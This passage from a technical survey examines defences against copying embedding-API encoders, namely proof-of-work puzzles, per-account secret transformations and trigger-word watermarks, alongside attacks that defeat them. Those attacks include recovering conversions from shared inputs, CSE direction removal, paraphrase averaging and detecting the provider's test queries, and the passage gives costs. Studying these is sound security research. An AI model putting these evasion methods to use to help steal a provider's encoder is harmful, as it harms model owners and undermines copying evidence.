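PATE does not work for encoders because its teachers vote on classes, which encoders do not output. The usual substitute, the entropy of a classifier's output, does not work either, because it measures how evenly the classifier spreads probability over the classes, and an embedding's entries are not probabilities. The provider could compute the entropy of the input image instead, but Dziedzic and colleagues point out in their paper on self-supervised encoders that this is unrelated to what the encoder reveals. They add that the defence needs to know what normal use looks like, and almost any input could be normal for an encoder.

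Dubiński and colleagues suggest using a customer's coverage of the embedding space to set how hard a puzzle the customer must solve, how long they must wait or how much extra they must pay, though they tested none of these. The customer would still get exact vectors, so a stock-photo library mistaken for a copier would face extra computation, delays or charges but keep a working search engine.

The time an attacker spends solving puzzles depends on the size of the attack. The table applies Dziedzic and colleagues' solving times to an attack the size of StolenEncoder's on Clarifai and one the size of Tamber and colleagues' on OpenAI. It assumes one puzzle per query and rounds the easiest puzzle's solving time up to one second.

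| Zero bits | Time per puzzle | 5,000 queries, one processor | 9 million queries, one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 second | 1.4 hours | 104 days |
| 24 | 20 seconds | 28 hours | 5.7 years |
| 28 | 511 seconds | 30 days | 146 years |

An attacker can solve many puzzles at once, so a hundred processors would finish the 104 days of work in about a day. If a processor core rents for five cents an hour, the one-second puzzles add 7 cents to the cost of the small attack and $125 to the large one, and the 20-second puzzles add $1.39 and $2,500. The embeddings for the large attack cost $88 from OpenAI.

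Faster hardware would shorten these solving times. The 511-second figure implies only about half a million hashes per second. A graphics card that computed five billion per second would solve a 28-bit puzzle in a twentieth of a second, and all nine million puzzles in less than six days. An attacker training a surrogate already has a graphics card, but many customers don't.

If every customer got the same puzzles, a company embedding nine million documents would spend as much on solving them as the attacker. The one-second puzzle would raise the cost of using OpenAI's large model by about 140%, and none of the extra money would go to the provider.

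Linking the difficulty to coverage would keep the work light for customers with narrow tasks, but also for attackers who send few queries. Suppose the solving time follows B4B's curve and reaches 20 seconds at 80% coverage. An attacker sending 5,000 random images would need less than an hour of processor time, even if the images spread evenly over the buckets. An attacker or an honest search company sending nine million texts, nearly all at 80% coverage, would need more than five years of processor time.

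## Giving each customer a different version of the embedding space

B4B tracks how much of the embedding space each account covers, so an attacker can stay under its limits by spreading queries across several accounts, known as sybil accounts. One account could send only pictures of animals and another only pictures of vehicles, and each would look like a customer with a narrow task.

Dubiński and colleagues give each account its own version of the embedding space. The provider picks a secret random transformation for each new account and applies it to every vector that the account receives. Vectors from different accounts are therefore not directly comparable, and an attacker who combines vectors from several accounts has to convert them all to one space before training a surrogate on them.

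The simplest transformations shuffle the entries of each vector or insert constants, at the end (padding) or at random positions. An affine map multiplies the vector by a secret matrix and adds a secret vector. A binary code divides the space into random regions and replaces each vector with a string of bits that identifies its region. The provider can also combine several of these transformations.

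### Why most tasks still work

A rotation in two dimensions shows why customers can still use transformed vectors. The toy embeddings of the cat and kitten sentences both end in zero, so this example uses only their first two numbers. Suppose the provider leaves the first account's vectors unchanged and rotates the second account's by 90°, which changes (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*).

| Sentence | First account | Second account |
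|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Kitten | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The cosine similarity between cat and kitten is 0.96 in both accounts. But the similarity between the first account's cat vector and the second account's cat vector is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, as if they came from unrelated sentences.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation matrix *R* satisfies $R^{T}R = I$, so for any two vectors *x* and *y*:

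$$(Rx)\cdot(Ry) = x^{T}R^{T}R\,y = x\cdot y$$

Rotating all of a customer's embeddings in the same way preserves their lengths, angles and distances, so search results stay the same. Shuffling the coordinates of every vector in the same way also preserves all of these, and padding every vector with the same constants preserves distances.

An affine map can also stretch the space, which matters more for search than for classification. If a linear classifier scores *x* by $w \cdot x$, a new one can get the same score from $Ax + b$ with weights $(A^{-1})^{T}w$ and a different constant. A search engine has no trained layer to adjust this way. Suppose a third sentence has the embedding (0.96, 0.28), slightly further from the cat than the kitten is. If the provider multiplies the first entry of every embedding by ten, the third sentence becomes the cat's nearest neighbour.

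Dubiński and colleagues measured the cost to customers with linear classifiers on two encoders, SimSiam and DINO, without adding any noise.

| Customer's accuracy (%) | SimSiam, CIFAR10 | SimSiam, SVHN | DINO, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 90.41 | 75.47 | 70.66 |
| Affine | 90.24 | 74.96 | 69.77 |
| Padding and shuffling | 90.40 | 75.47 | 70.44 |
| Affine, padding and shuffling | 90.18 | 74.86 | 69.49 |
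| Binary | 88.78 | 68.42 | 59.53 |

The binary code lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR10 but by 7 and 11 points on SVHN. The other transformations lowered it only slightly, but these tests can't show whether search would still work after an affine map that stretches the space.

### Results against several accounts

In the main sybil test, Dubiński and colleagues gave each account a different affine map. The attacker sent the same 10,000 images from two accounts, trained a linear model to convert one account's vectors into the other's space, and then trained a surrogate on all the vectors. The total number of queries stayed at about 100,000 as the number of accounts grew.

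| Accounts | Queries per account | Copy on CIFAR10 (%) | Copy on SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no defence | 100,000 | 68.10 | 61.50 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 12.01 | 19.96 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 35.72 | 19.74 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 39.56 | 23.41 |
| 3 | 33,300 | 33.87 | 21.16 |
| 4 | 25,000 | 33.98 | 21.21 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 32.65 | 29.63 |
| 6 | 16,700 | 26.62 | 24.32 |

On CIFAR10, a second account raised the copy's accuracy by less than four points over a single account with 50,000 queries, and further accounts lowered it. The pattern on SVHN is less clear, since five accounts did best. For DINO, a copy made with two accounts reached 45.56% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 42.02% for one made with a single account and 50,000 queries, and 75.07% for a copy of an undefended encoder made with 100,000 queries.

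Dubiński and colleagues conclude that sybil attacks become impractical as accounts multiply, because ten accounts would leave no usable data. That result depends on the attacker's budget, since ten accounts with 10,000 queries each would spend every query on the shared images. The researchers also write that the number of conversions would grow super-exponentially if each account shared images only with the next. But a chain of *n* accounts needs only *n* − 1 conversions, though errors could build up along it.

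The test may also not have included the attack that the transformations are meant to stop. All the accounts sent ImageNet images, and unless the attacker sorted these by subject, each account covered much of the embedding space and so received noisy vectors. An attacker who limited each account to images of a narrow subject would receive less noise.

### How many shared inputs reveal the conversion

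Suppose two accounts receive $y_1 = A_1x + b_1$ and $y_2 = A_2x + b_2$ for the same input, where *x* is the original embedding with *d* entries. If the matrices are invertible, the attacker can eliminate *x*:

$$y_1 = My_2 + c, \qquad M = A_1A_2^{-1}, \qquad c = b_1 - Mb_2$$

The conversion is itself affine. *M* has *d*² unknown entries and *c* has *d*, for a total of *d*(*d* + 1). Each shared input gives *d* equations, so *d* + 1 inputs determine the conversion exactly, as long as their vectors don't all lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace. The attacker can do this without learning either account's secret map.

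For the 2,048-number SimSiam vectors, 2,049 shared images are enough, about a fifth of the number Dubiński and colleagues used. For a text encoder that outputs 3,072 numbers, embedding 3,073 texts of 100 tokens would cost four cents per account at OpenAI's price, so the price of overlapping queries gives almost no protection.

Privacy researchers had studied a similar problem long before embedding services existed. Some organisations wanted to rotate confidential records before sharing them, so that others could analyse the data without seeing the originals. Liu, Giannella and Kargupta's *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (2006) considers one attacker who knows some original records and their rotated versions, and another who has only a separate sample of similar data. *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known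 Inputs* (2013) examines attackers who know fewer records than the data have dimensions.

Noise makes the conversion less exact, but B4B adds very little at first. Even if 2,049 images were spread evenly over its buckets, they would fill only 39% of the buckets, and the noise would be about 0.0009. Calculating the conversion from the minimum number of inputs can magnify small errors, so an attacker would need more inputs in practice. More noise would protect the maps better but would also harm honest customers. Ren and colleagues also showed that attackers can partly remove noise before training.

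A nonlinear transformation such as the binary code avoids the *d* + 1 limit. The binary code was the hardest to convert in Dubiński and colleagues' tests, even with 10,000 shared queries. However, a nonlinear transformation can't preserve every distance between vectors, because any transformation that does is a rotation or reflection, perhaps with a shift, and so is affine. A search service would have to distort its customers' distances to get this protection.

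Xiao and colleagues developed an attack that defeats all three parts of B4B. They presented it in October 2025 and published it in January 2026. They write that the copied encoder performs "almost as well as the original". This is unsurprising for affine transformations, because a few shared inputs are enough to determine the conversion.

### One account can be enough

An attacker with one account can train a surrogate on the vectors it receives without converting them. If they all have the form $Af(x) + b$, the surrogate learns to produce $Af(x) + b$ too. These are the same embeddings the provider sells to the account's owner, so a good copy works for any task the owner could do with the service.

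*WET* (Shetty, Xu and Lau, 2024) provides evidence from text, although it used a secret linear map as a watermark. The researchers applied one map to all the vectors from an OpenAI encoder and trained a BERT model to copy the results. Classifiers using the copy's vectors reached 94.58% accuracy on spam detection, 93.07% on the sentiment of film reviews and 93.15% on news topics. Copies trained on vectors that had a different watermark and no linear map scored within 0.4 points of these figures. These classification tasks are easy, so the results are weak evidence of how well such a copy would work for search.

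Per-account transformations therefore add protection only when a single account can't collect enough clean vectors for an attack. StolenEncoder needed only 5,000 queries to copy Clarifai's service, few enough to send from one account.

The transformations make it harder to produce an interchangeable copy. A surrogate trained through one account produces vectors in that account's space, so they can't be used to search an index that another customer built. An attacker who wanted to sell cheap queries to the provider's existing customers would need a separate conversion for each of them. But a customer who wanted to buy those queries could easily supply enough texts and vectors to compute the conversion.

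### Matching spaces without shared inputs

Several recent methods align two embedding spaces without shared inputs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the first such method for whole texts, vec2vec, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They were concerned about privacy, because a thief who steals a database of vectors from an unknown encoder could translate them into a known encoder's space and infer what the documents were about.

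Vec2vec trains networks to translate vectors between two embedding spaces, in both directions. One part of the loss rewards translations that look like real vectors from the other space. Another penalizes vectors that end up far from their starting point after being translated there and back, and a third penalizes changes in the similarities between vectors. Jha and colleagues trained it on a million passages per encoder, with no passage shared between the two sets. They checked whether each translated vector was closest to the right one among 8,192 candidates.

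For pairs of text encoders, it was closest 82–100% of the time. When one of the encoders was CLIP, the rate ranged from almost zero to 72%. On medical records, which were very different from the training passages, it ranged from 1% to 100%. In one test, the rate was 81% with 50,000 vectors from the first encoder but only 1% with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

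*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got results similar to or better than vec2vec's with far less compute. The method groups each encoder's vectors into clusters, matches the clusters by their similarities to one another, then fits a nearly pure rotation and refines it. With about 26,000 sentences per encoder, it found the right vector 96–100% of the time. It ran in under ten minutes on an ordinary CPU, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU.

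These methods work because independently trained encoders arrange texts in similar ways. Aligning the embeddings of two accounts on one service should be easier, since a secret rotation preserves the arrangement exactly. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) aligns image and text encoders without paired examples and finds that the similarity of the two geometries strongly predicts success. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, report that their method matches supervised results with little or no supervision in tasks such as aligning words across languages.

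A rotation could still stay secret if the data were symmetrical. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* that distances and distributions determine a unique alignment only if the data have no symmetry. If embeddings were spread perfectly uniformly over a sphere, every rotation would fit equally well. Contrastive training pushes embeddings towards such a spread, but the paper shows that even a tiny irregularity can break a symmetry. Near-symmetries still cause errors in practice. On photographs of faces, the paper's method succeeded in 28 of 35 runs and matched faces to their mirror images in the other seven.

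Stretching the space would defeat methods that look for a rotation. In one of Syrota and colleagues' tests on pictures of clothing, the two models' spaces differed by more than a rotation, and the best rigid map found the right match only 7.1% of the time, even when fitted to true pairs. A more flexible map fitted to the same pairs found it 99.8% of the time. A provider could stretch the space for customers who use the embeddings for classification, but stretching would distort search results.

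These methods need similar data from both spaces, which is the larger obstacle for a sybil attacker. Jha et al. and Dar each drew both sets of texts from the same collection. If one account sends only medical papers and another only football reports, there is little common structure to match. The attacker would have to send a similar mixture of texts from every account, which would increase the coverage that B4B tracks.

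Services that embed both images and text have an additional weakness. The provider must apply the same rotation to an account's image and text vectors so that search across the two works. An attacker who works out the conversion for images therefore also has it for text. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) shows that this holds even between separately trained models, where a rotation fitted on pictures of pets also aligned the text vectors.

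### Costs of running the defence

Honest customers also combine vectors from different accounts. If a company's legal and sales departments have separate accounts, neither can search the other's index. A merger would cause the same problem on a larger scale. The provider could give the whole company one transformation, but it would then have to check which accounts belong to the same company. Public collections of embeddings, such as the ones Cohere released for MS MARCO, would be useless to customers who embed their queries through their own accounts.

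Secret maps also conflict with some features that providers advertise. One of the compatible Voyage 4 encoders is free to download, so customers can run it themselves and search an index built through the API. A secret map would break that compatibility. The free encoder would also give an attacker untransformed vectors in nearly the same space, which would help reveal the map.

Caching is a smaller problem, because the provider can store the original vector of a common input and apply each account's map when it sends the result. A full matrix for 3,072-number vectors takes up about 38 megabytes, but the provider can regenerate it from a short secret key instead of storing one per account. Caching is harder for anyone outside the provider. A reseller that uses several accounts, for instance, would need a separate copy of each vector for every account.

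Changing a secret map takes more work than changing a password, because the customer's stored vectors will not match new ones. Re-embedding a billion 100-token passages would cost $13,000 at OpenAI's price. The provider could instead convert the old vectors or give the customer the conversion from the old map to the new one. Neither option would affect a surrogate that an attacker had already trained.

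## Trigger-word watermarks in text embeddings and their removal

A watermark is meant to help a provider after an attacker has copied its encoder, which none of the defences so far does. The provider hides a pattern in the embeddings it sells, a surrogate trained on them learns the pattern, and the provider later looks for it in a rival's service as evidence of copying. The provider must be able to query the copy, so a watermark can't expose an attacker who uses a surrogate privately to avoid paying for the API.

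### How EmbMarker hides a secret vector

*Are You Copying My Model?* (Peng, Yi and colleagues, 2023) introduced EmbMarker, the first watermark for text-embedding services. The provider counts word frequencies in a large body of general text and randomly picks 20 trigger words from those with a frequency between 0.5% and 1%. The provider also picks a secret vector, $e_t$, of the same length as its embeddings.

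When a customer's text contains trigger words, the API mixes the secret vector into the text's embedding, $e_o$. If the text contains *k* different trigger words, the weight *Q* of the secret vector and the embedding $e_p$ that the customer receives are:

$$Q = \frac{\min(k, 4)}{4}, \qquad e_p = \frac{(1-Q)\,e_o + Q\,e_t}{\lVert (1-Q)\,e_o + Q\,e_t \rVert}$$

Suppose a text's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the secret vector $e_t$, and the text contains two trigger words, which make *Q* = 0.5. The dot product of the mixture with $e_t$ is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.85, and the mixture's length is √(0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.7) = √0.85 ≈ 0.92. The cosine similarity rises from 0.7 to 0.85/0.92 ≈ 0.92. A single trigger word would raise the similarity only to 0.82, and the marked vector would still have a similarity of 0.98 to the original. Most of the marked texts in the tests contained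 only one trigger word.

Rarer trigger words would mark too few texts for a surrogate to learn the pattern. More common ones would distort many customers' embeddings and make the marked vectors easier to spot.

The formula works poorly for long documents. The OpenAI encoder that Peng and colleagues used accepts up to 8,192 tokens, and a document of that length would probably contain at least four of the 20 trigger words. *Q* would then be 1, and the API would return the secret vector itself, so a customer's search engine couldn't tell such documents apart. An attacker could also discover the secret vector by sending different long lists of common words and noticing that they all return the same vector. Capping *Q* below 1 would avoid both problems but weaken the watermark.

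### Testing a suspect service

To test a suspect service, the provider sends it some texts of four trigger words and others of four ordinary words. The provider then computes each returned vector's cosine similarity to the secret vector. If the service runs on a copy, the trigger texts should score higher on average.

The provider also needs to know whether the difference could be due to chance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of scores by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

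$$D = \max_{x}\,\lvert F_{\mathrm{trigger}}(x) - F_{\mathrm{ordinary}}(x) \rvert$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of a set's scores that are at most *x*. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. With 20 texts in each set, the p-value is smallest, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, when every score in one set is higher than every score in the other. Peng and colleagues suggest claiming infringement when the p-value is below 0.005.

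They added the mark to embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and trained a BERT surrogate on the marked embeddings with a squared-error loss. The accuracy figures are for classifiers that a customer trains on the provider's embeddings.

| | SST2 (film reviews) | MIND (news) | AG News | Enron (spam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's accuracy without the mark (%) | 93.76 | 77.30 | 93.74 | 94.74 |
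| Customer's accuracy with the mark (%) | 93.55 | 77.29 | 93.66 | 94.78 |
| Cosine difference, copy of unmarked service | −0.001 | −0.008 | 0.007 | −0.002 |
| Cosine difference, copy of marked service | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.129 | 0.062 |
| p-value, copy of marked service | < 10⁻⁵ | < 10⁻⁵ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁶ |

The watermark barely changed accuracy for customers, and the test detected every copy. The surrogate responded to text containing four trigger words even when no text in its query set contained that many.

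An attacker could try to evade the test by shuffling the entries of every vector its service returns in the same way. This preserves the similarities between vectors, so customers would notice nothing, but the vectors would no longer line up with the stored secret vector. Peng and colleagues therefore use the embedding of a secret text as the secret vector. The provider asks the suspect service to embed that text and compares the service's other vectors with the result. With this change, the test still detected the copies after the attacker shifted the entries, with cosine differences between 0.025 and 0.086.

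### Finding and removing the shared direction

EmbMarker adds the same vector to every marked embedding. *WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) introduced CSE (clustering, selection and elimination), an attack that can find and remove this vector.

The attacker first sorts the purchased embeddings into about 20 clusters, mainly to reduce the number of pairs to compare. It then embeds the same texts with a free encoder that has no watermark. Two texts about unrelated subjects should have dissimilar vectors under both encoders. If they are unusually similar only under the paid one, both may contain the secret vector. The attacker collects the most suspicious pairs and computes their main principal components, the directions that account for most of the vectors' content. Finally, it removes each of these directions, *c*, from every embedding *e*:

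$$e' = e - (e \cdot c)\,c$$

Here *c* has length 1, and the attacker rescales *e*′ to length 1 before removing the next direction. The standard attack removes 50 of 1,536 directions. Shetty and colleagues could rebuild the secret vector from those 50 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.99, so removing them erased nearly all of the mark.

The attacker doesn't need to know the trigger words or the secret vector, and it sends no extra queries. The table shows the results against EmbMarker.

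| | SST2 | MIND | AG News | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine difference before CSE | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.128 | 0.059 |
| Cosine difference after CSE | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| p-value after CSE | > 0.04 | > 0.21 | > 0.22 | > 0.62 |
| Accuracy before CSE (%) | 93.1 | 77.2 | 93.5 | 94.6 |
| Accuracy after CSE (%) | 90.5 | 75.5 | 92.9 | 95.6 |
| Accuracy after CSE, no watermark present (%) | 87.0 | 74.8 | 93.0 | 95.5 |

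CSE removed the watermark and lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 points. It does more damage when the embeddings have no watermark, and an attacker doesn't know whether a service uses one. On SST2, accuracy with unmarked embeddings fell from 93.4% to 87.0% because the attack removed 50 directions of useful content. Shetty and colleagues describe this damage as minor.

These accuracy figures probably understate the harm, because they cover only classification. Kisako and colleagues' compression tests showed that damaged embeddings can still work well for classification when they are nearly useless for search. The watermark papers report no results for search, so they don't show whether a cleaned copy would be good enough to sell for that use.

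### WARDEN's several secret vectors

WARDEN, the defence that Shetty and colleagues proposed in the same paper, uses several secret vectors instead of one. The provider divides the trigger words into groups and gives each group its own vector. The mixture of vectors in a text's embedding depends on which groups its trigger words belong to. The provider tests a suspect service for each vector separately and claims infringement if any test is positive, so an attacker has to remove every vector.

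Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of five independent tests has a 0.5% chance of flagging an innocent service, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995⁵, or 2.5%. With ten tests, the chance is 4.9%. Shetty and colleagues saw this problem in their results, where p-values became unreliable with many secret vectors, and they recommend checking the cosine differences too.

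In their experiments, CSE became less effective as they added secret vectors, but it could still succeed in some cases by removing more directions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting loss of accuracy in *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS*. Removing 1,000 directions, nearly two-thirds of the total, from WARDEN's embeddings cut accuracy from 94.0% to 81.4% on SST2 and from 77.2% to 67.0% on MIND. Accuracy on Enron stayed at about 94%, evidently because spam detection is too easy to show whether an attack has damaged the embeddings.

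### Averaging over paraphrases

Paraphrasing a text can replace its trigger words without changing its meaning. In their later paper on WET, a watermark that needs no trigger words, Shetty and colleagues used paraphrasing to attack EmbMarker and WARDEN. The attacker writes up to five paraphrases of each text, buys an embedding of each paraphrase and trains the surrogate on the average of those embeddings.

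In a simple model from their paper, each word has a 0.5% chance of being a trigger, so a 50-word text contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%. Without paraphrasing, these texts carry the full mark and the rest carry none, so a surrogate can learn which words cause it. With five independent paraphrases, about 71% of the averages contain some of the mark, but only 0.05% contain it at full strength. The total amount of watermark in the training data stays the same, but it is spread so evenly that the surrogate can hardly learn the connection to the trigger words that the provider's test depends on.

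The table shows how well the test separated trigger texts from ordinary ones when GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases. The score is the probability that a random trigger text has a higher cosine similarity to the secret vector than a random ordinary text, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

| Separation (%) | Enron | SST2 | MIND | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbMarker | 93.5 | 95.0 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
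| EmbMarker, averaged paraphrases | 49.8 | 68.2 | 67.8 | 99.2 |
| WARDEN | 97.4 | 86.8 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| WARDEN, averaged paraphrases | 68.9 | 75.9 | 79.4 | 100.0 |
| No watermark, averaged paraphrases | 57.3 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 88.5 |

Scores around 70% are weak evidence of a watermark, because copies of an unmarked service scored almost as high on SST2 and MIND. The attack failed on AG News. Shetty and colleagues attribute this to its longer texts, because a paraphrase of a long text is likely to contain some trigger word. An attacker could avoid the problem by using short texts.

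Accuracy fell by less than two points. Averaging was essential, because when the researchers added the paraphrases to the training data as separate examples, the surrogates learned the watermark well, and the separation was above 96% on every dataset.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the watermark but has to pay for the paraphrases and the extra embeddings. GPT-3.5 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. For the 677 million tokens in Tamber and colleagues' attack on OpenAI, five paraphrases per text would cost about $5,400, and embedding them would cost $440, compared with $88 for the original texts. Translating each text into another language and back with a free model removed the watermark about as well as paraphrasing did on Enron and SST2, but hardly at all on MIND.

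*Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025), a thesis that includes the work on WET, identifies reliance on trigger words as the weakness that makes paraphrasing effective.

### Adding unrelated text to expose the mark

Adding an unrelated passage to the end of a text changes an ordinary embedding a lot, but it changes a marked embedding less because the trigger words are still there and the secret vector stays the same. In *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile*, Fei, Yi and colleagues (2024) used this difference to identify marked texts.

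Suppose a passage changes a text enough that the clean embeddings before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each has a similarity of 0.7 to the secret vector. The similarity between the two marked embeddings is then 0.68 if the text contains one trigger word and 0.85 if it contains two.

For each text, the attacker uses a small free encoder to choose the ten least similar passages. It adds each passage to the text separately and buys embeddings of the ten combined texts. It then uses principal components again to measure how widely these embeddings and the original are spread. The attacker treats texts whose embeddings stay close together as suspicious and deletes them before training the surrogate. Fei and colleagues tried this with 5,000 texts from each dataset.

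| | Enron | SST2 | MIND | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbMarker: marked texts deleted (%) | 91.5 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| EmbMarker: unmarked texts deleted (%) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| WARDEN: marked texts deleted (%) | 92.9 | 95.7 | 84.2 | 96.9 |
| WARDEN: unmarked texts deleted (%) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 20.2 |

The attack raised EmbMarker's p-values to around 0.1, well above any usual threshold, but raised WARDEN's only to around 0.01. At that level, WARDEN's watermark would be missed at Peng and colleagues' threshold of 0.005 but detected at 0.05, so the attack did not clearly defeat it.

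Downstream accuracy fell by less than two points, since the attack leaves the remaining embeddings unchanged. But on AG News, the attacker had to discard about 30% of its texts, most of which had no watermark. The queries are a bigger expense, because each text needs 11 embeddings instead of one. An attack the size of Tamber and colleagues' would cost at least $968 in OpenAI embeddings, not counting the added passages.

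### Why a mark that is easy to verify is easy to find

A surrogate learns a watermark only if the pattern recurs throughout its training data. Fei and colleagues' figures imply that EmbMarker marked between 3% and 13% of the texts in each dataset. If the marked embeddings all contain the same secret vector, averaging *n* of them preserves that vector at full strength, while the unrelated differences between the texts shrink by a factor of about √*n*. The provider's test depends on this effect, but an attacker who has collected the same embeddings can average them too.

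The provider has an advantage because it knows which texts carry the mark. An attacker can narrow them down with a free encoder, as in CSE, or with added passages. The provider could hide the mark better by making it weaker or rarer, but then the surrogate might not learn it.

### ESpeW: different positions in each vector

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with ESpeW (embedding-specific watermark). It also uses trigger words and a secret vector, but it copies only some of the secret vector's entries into each marked embedding. By default, it replaces the 20% of the embedding's entries that have the smallest absolute values, then rescales the embedding to length 1. These entries matter least to the embedding's direction, and their positions differ from text to text.

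For example, suppose the secret vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and the API replaces one entry per embedding. It changes (0.8, 0.1, −0.5, 0.3) to (0.8, −0.5, −0.5, 0.3), and (0.1, 0.7, 0.6, −0.4) to (0.5, 0.7, 0.6, −0.4). Both embeddings are now closer to the secret vector, but the changes don't share a direction that CSE could remove.

The share of replaced entries affects both detection and resistance to removal. At 5%, the test couldn't detect a copy. At 10%, the p-value was 0.004, and at 15% or more, detection was reliable. But if the share is too high, the replaced positions overlap so much that the embeddings again have a common direction, which CSE can remove. At 100%, the marked embedding is the secret vector itself.

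Wang and colleagues report that ESpeW's embeddings have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the originals, and that the test detected copies on all four datasets even after CSE had removed 1,000 directions. On SST2, this removal cut the accuracy of ESpeW's embeddings to 73.6%, which they present as a sign of the watermark's strength. But it also cut the accuracy of unmarked embeddings to 75.9%, so CSE itself caused nearly all of the loss.

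ESpeW is also vulnerable because every embedding that has a given entry replaced gets the same number there, apart from rescaling. An attacker can look for values that occur suspiciously often and set them to zero. When Wang and colleagues tested this attack, the cleaned embeddings' similarity to the originals had fallen to 0.65 by the time the p-value rose to 0.001.

They also tested paraphrasing on SST2, and the watermark survived. However, they kept only paraphrases whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.90 or 0.95 to the original's, whereas Shetty and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.80. The stricter cutoff favours paraphrases close to the original wording, which are more likely to keep the trigger words.

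### Conflicting results

*From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests on EmbMarker, WARDEN and ESpeW and got nearly the opposite result for the last two. The table gives p-values after CSE. Wang and colleagues' figures are for removing 50 directions.

| Watermark and source | SST2 | MIND | AG News | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARDEN, Fei and colleagues | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
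| WARDEN, Wang and colleagues | > 0.08 | > 0.33 | > 0.30 | > 0.57 |
| WARDEN, Li and colleagues | < 10⁻⁴ | < 10⁻⁴ | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| ESpeW, Wang and colleagues | < 10⁻¹⁰ | < 10⁻¹⁰ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ |
| ESpeW, Li and colleagues | > 0.34 | > 0.03 | > 0.34 | < 0.01 |

Li and colleagues also measured a similarity of only about 0.92 between ESpeW's embeddings and the originals, so they may have implemented ESpeW differently. How the provider tests the copy could matter too. Wang and colleagues asked the suspect service to embed the secret text, as in Peng and colleagues' answer to shuffling, and CSE changes that embedding along with the others. Their WARDEN results are questionable, because on AG News their test failed to detect WARDEN even before any attack.

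The papers also use different thresholds. Li and colleagues count a p-value below 0.05 as proof of copying, while Peng and colleagues suggest 0.005. A threshold of 0.05 is lenient for an accusation of theft, since it would flag about one innocent service in 20. Wang and colleagues use 0.001, and fewer than one in 10,000 of their 100,000 tests on unmarked models gave a false alarm. Li's and Wang's groups were each comparing their own watermark with rivals, and in each paper the group's own watermark survived every CSE test. An independent comparison with the same code and thresholds would be more convincing.

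### Recognising the provider's test

Li and colleagues also tested an attack that leaves the watermark in the surrogate but blocks the provider's test for it. The provider tests with strings of unrelated words, which look nothing like ordinary sentences. The attacker trains a BERT classifier to recognise these strings and returns random vectors for them.

This attack defeated EmbMarker, WARDEN and ESpeW on all four datasets, with p-values between about 0.08 and 0.98. The attacker has to know roughly what the test texts look like, which the published papers explain, but doesn't need to know the trigger words. The attack sends no extra queries to the provider. It also doesn't alter the training embeddings, so accuracy on the four datasets hardly changed. The false alarms might matter more in a search service, because real search queries, like the test texts, are often short strings of keywords.

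The provider could hide its trigger words in natural sentences, but the attacker could train its classifier on those too. Li and colleagues' own watermark, SemMark, marks regions of the embedding space instead of relying on trigger words, so the provider can test for it with ordinary texts.

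## Watermarks and fingerprints without trigger words

An attacker can dilute a trigger-word watermark by paraphrasing queries, and can evade the provider's test by detecting strings of trigger words. Newer designs avoid both problems by marking every embedding, or by marking texts according to their meaning. One recent method compares the shapes of two embedding spaces instead of adding a watermark.

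### WET: one secret matrix for every embedding

In WET, Shetty and colleagues multiply every embedding by a secret matrix *T* and rescale the result to length 1. To test a suspect service, the provider sends it ordinary texts, undoes the matrix on the returned vectors, and checks whether the results resemble its own unmarked embeddings:

$$e_p = \frac{T e_o}{\lVert T e_o \rVert}, \qquad e_o' = T^{+} e_p'$$

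Here $e_o$ is the original embedding, $e_p$ is what customers receive, $e_p'$ is the suspect's vector, and $T^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $T$. A copy trained on marked vectors learns to reproduce the mark, so applying $T^{+}$ to $e_p'$ should recover something close to $e_o$.

The provider puts 25 random positive weights at random positions in the first row of *T*, sets the rest to zero and scales the row to length 1. Each later row is the one above it, shifted by one place. A three-number version could be:

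$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix turns the toy embedding of the cat sentence, (0.80, 0.60, 0.00), into (1.00, 0.48, 0.48), or (0.83, 0.40, 0.40) after rescaling. Reversing the multiplication on the rescaled vector gives (0.66, 0.50, 0.00), which points in the same direction as the original.

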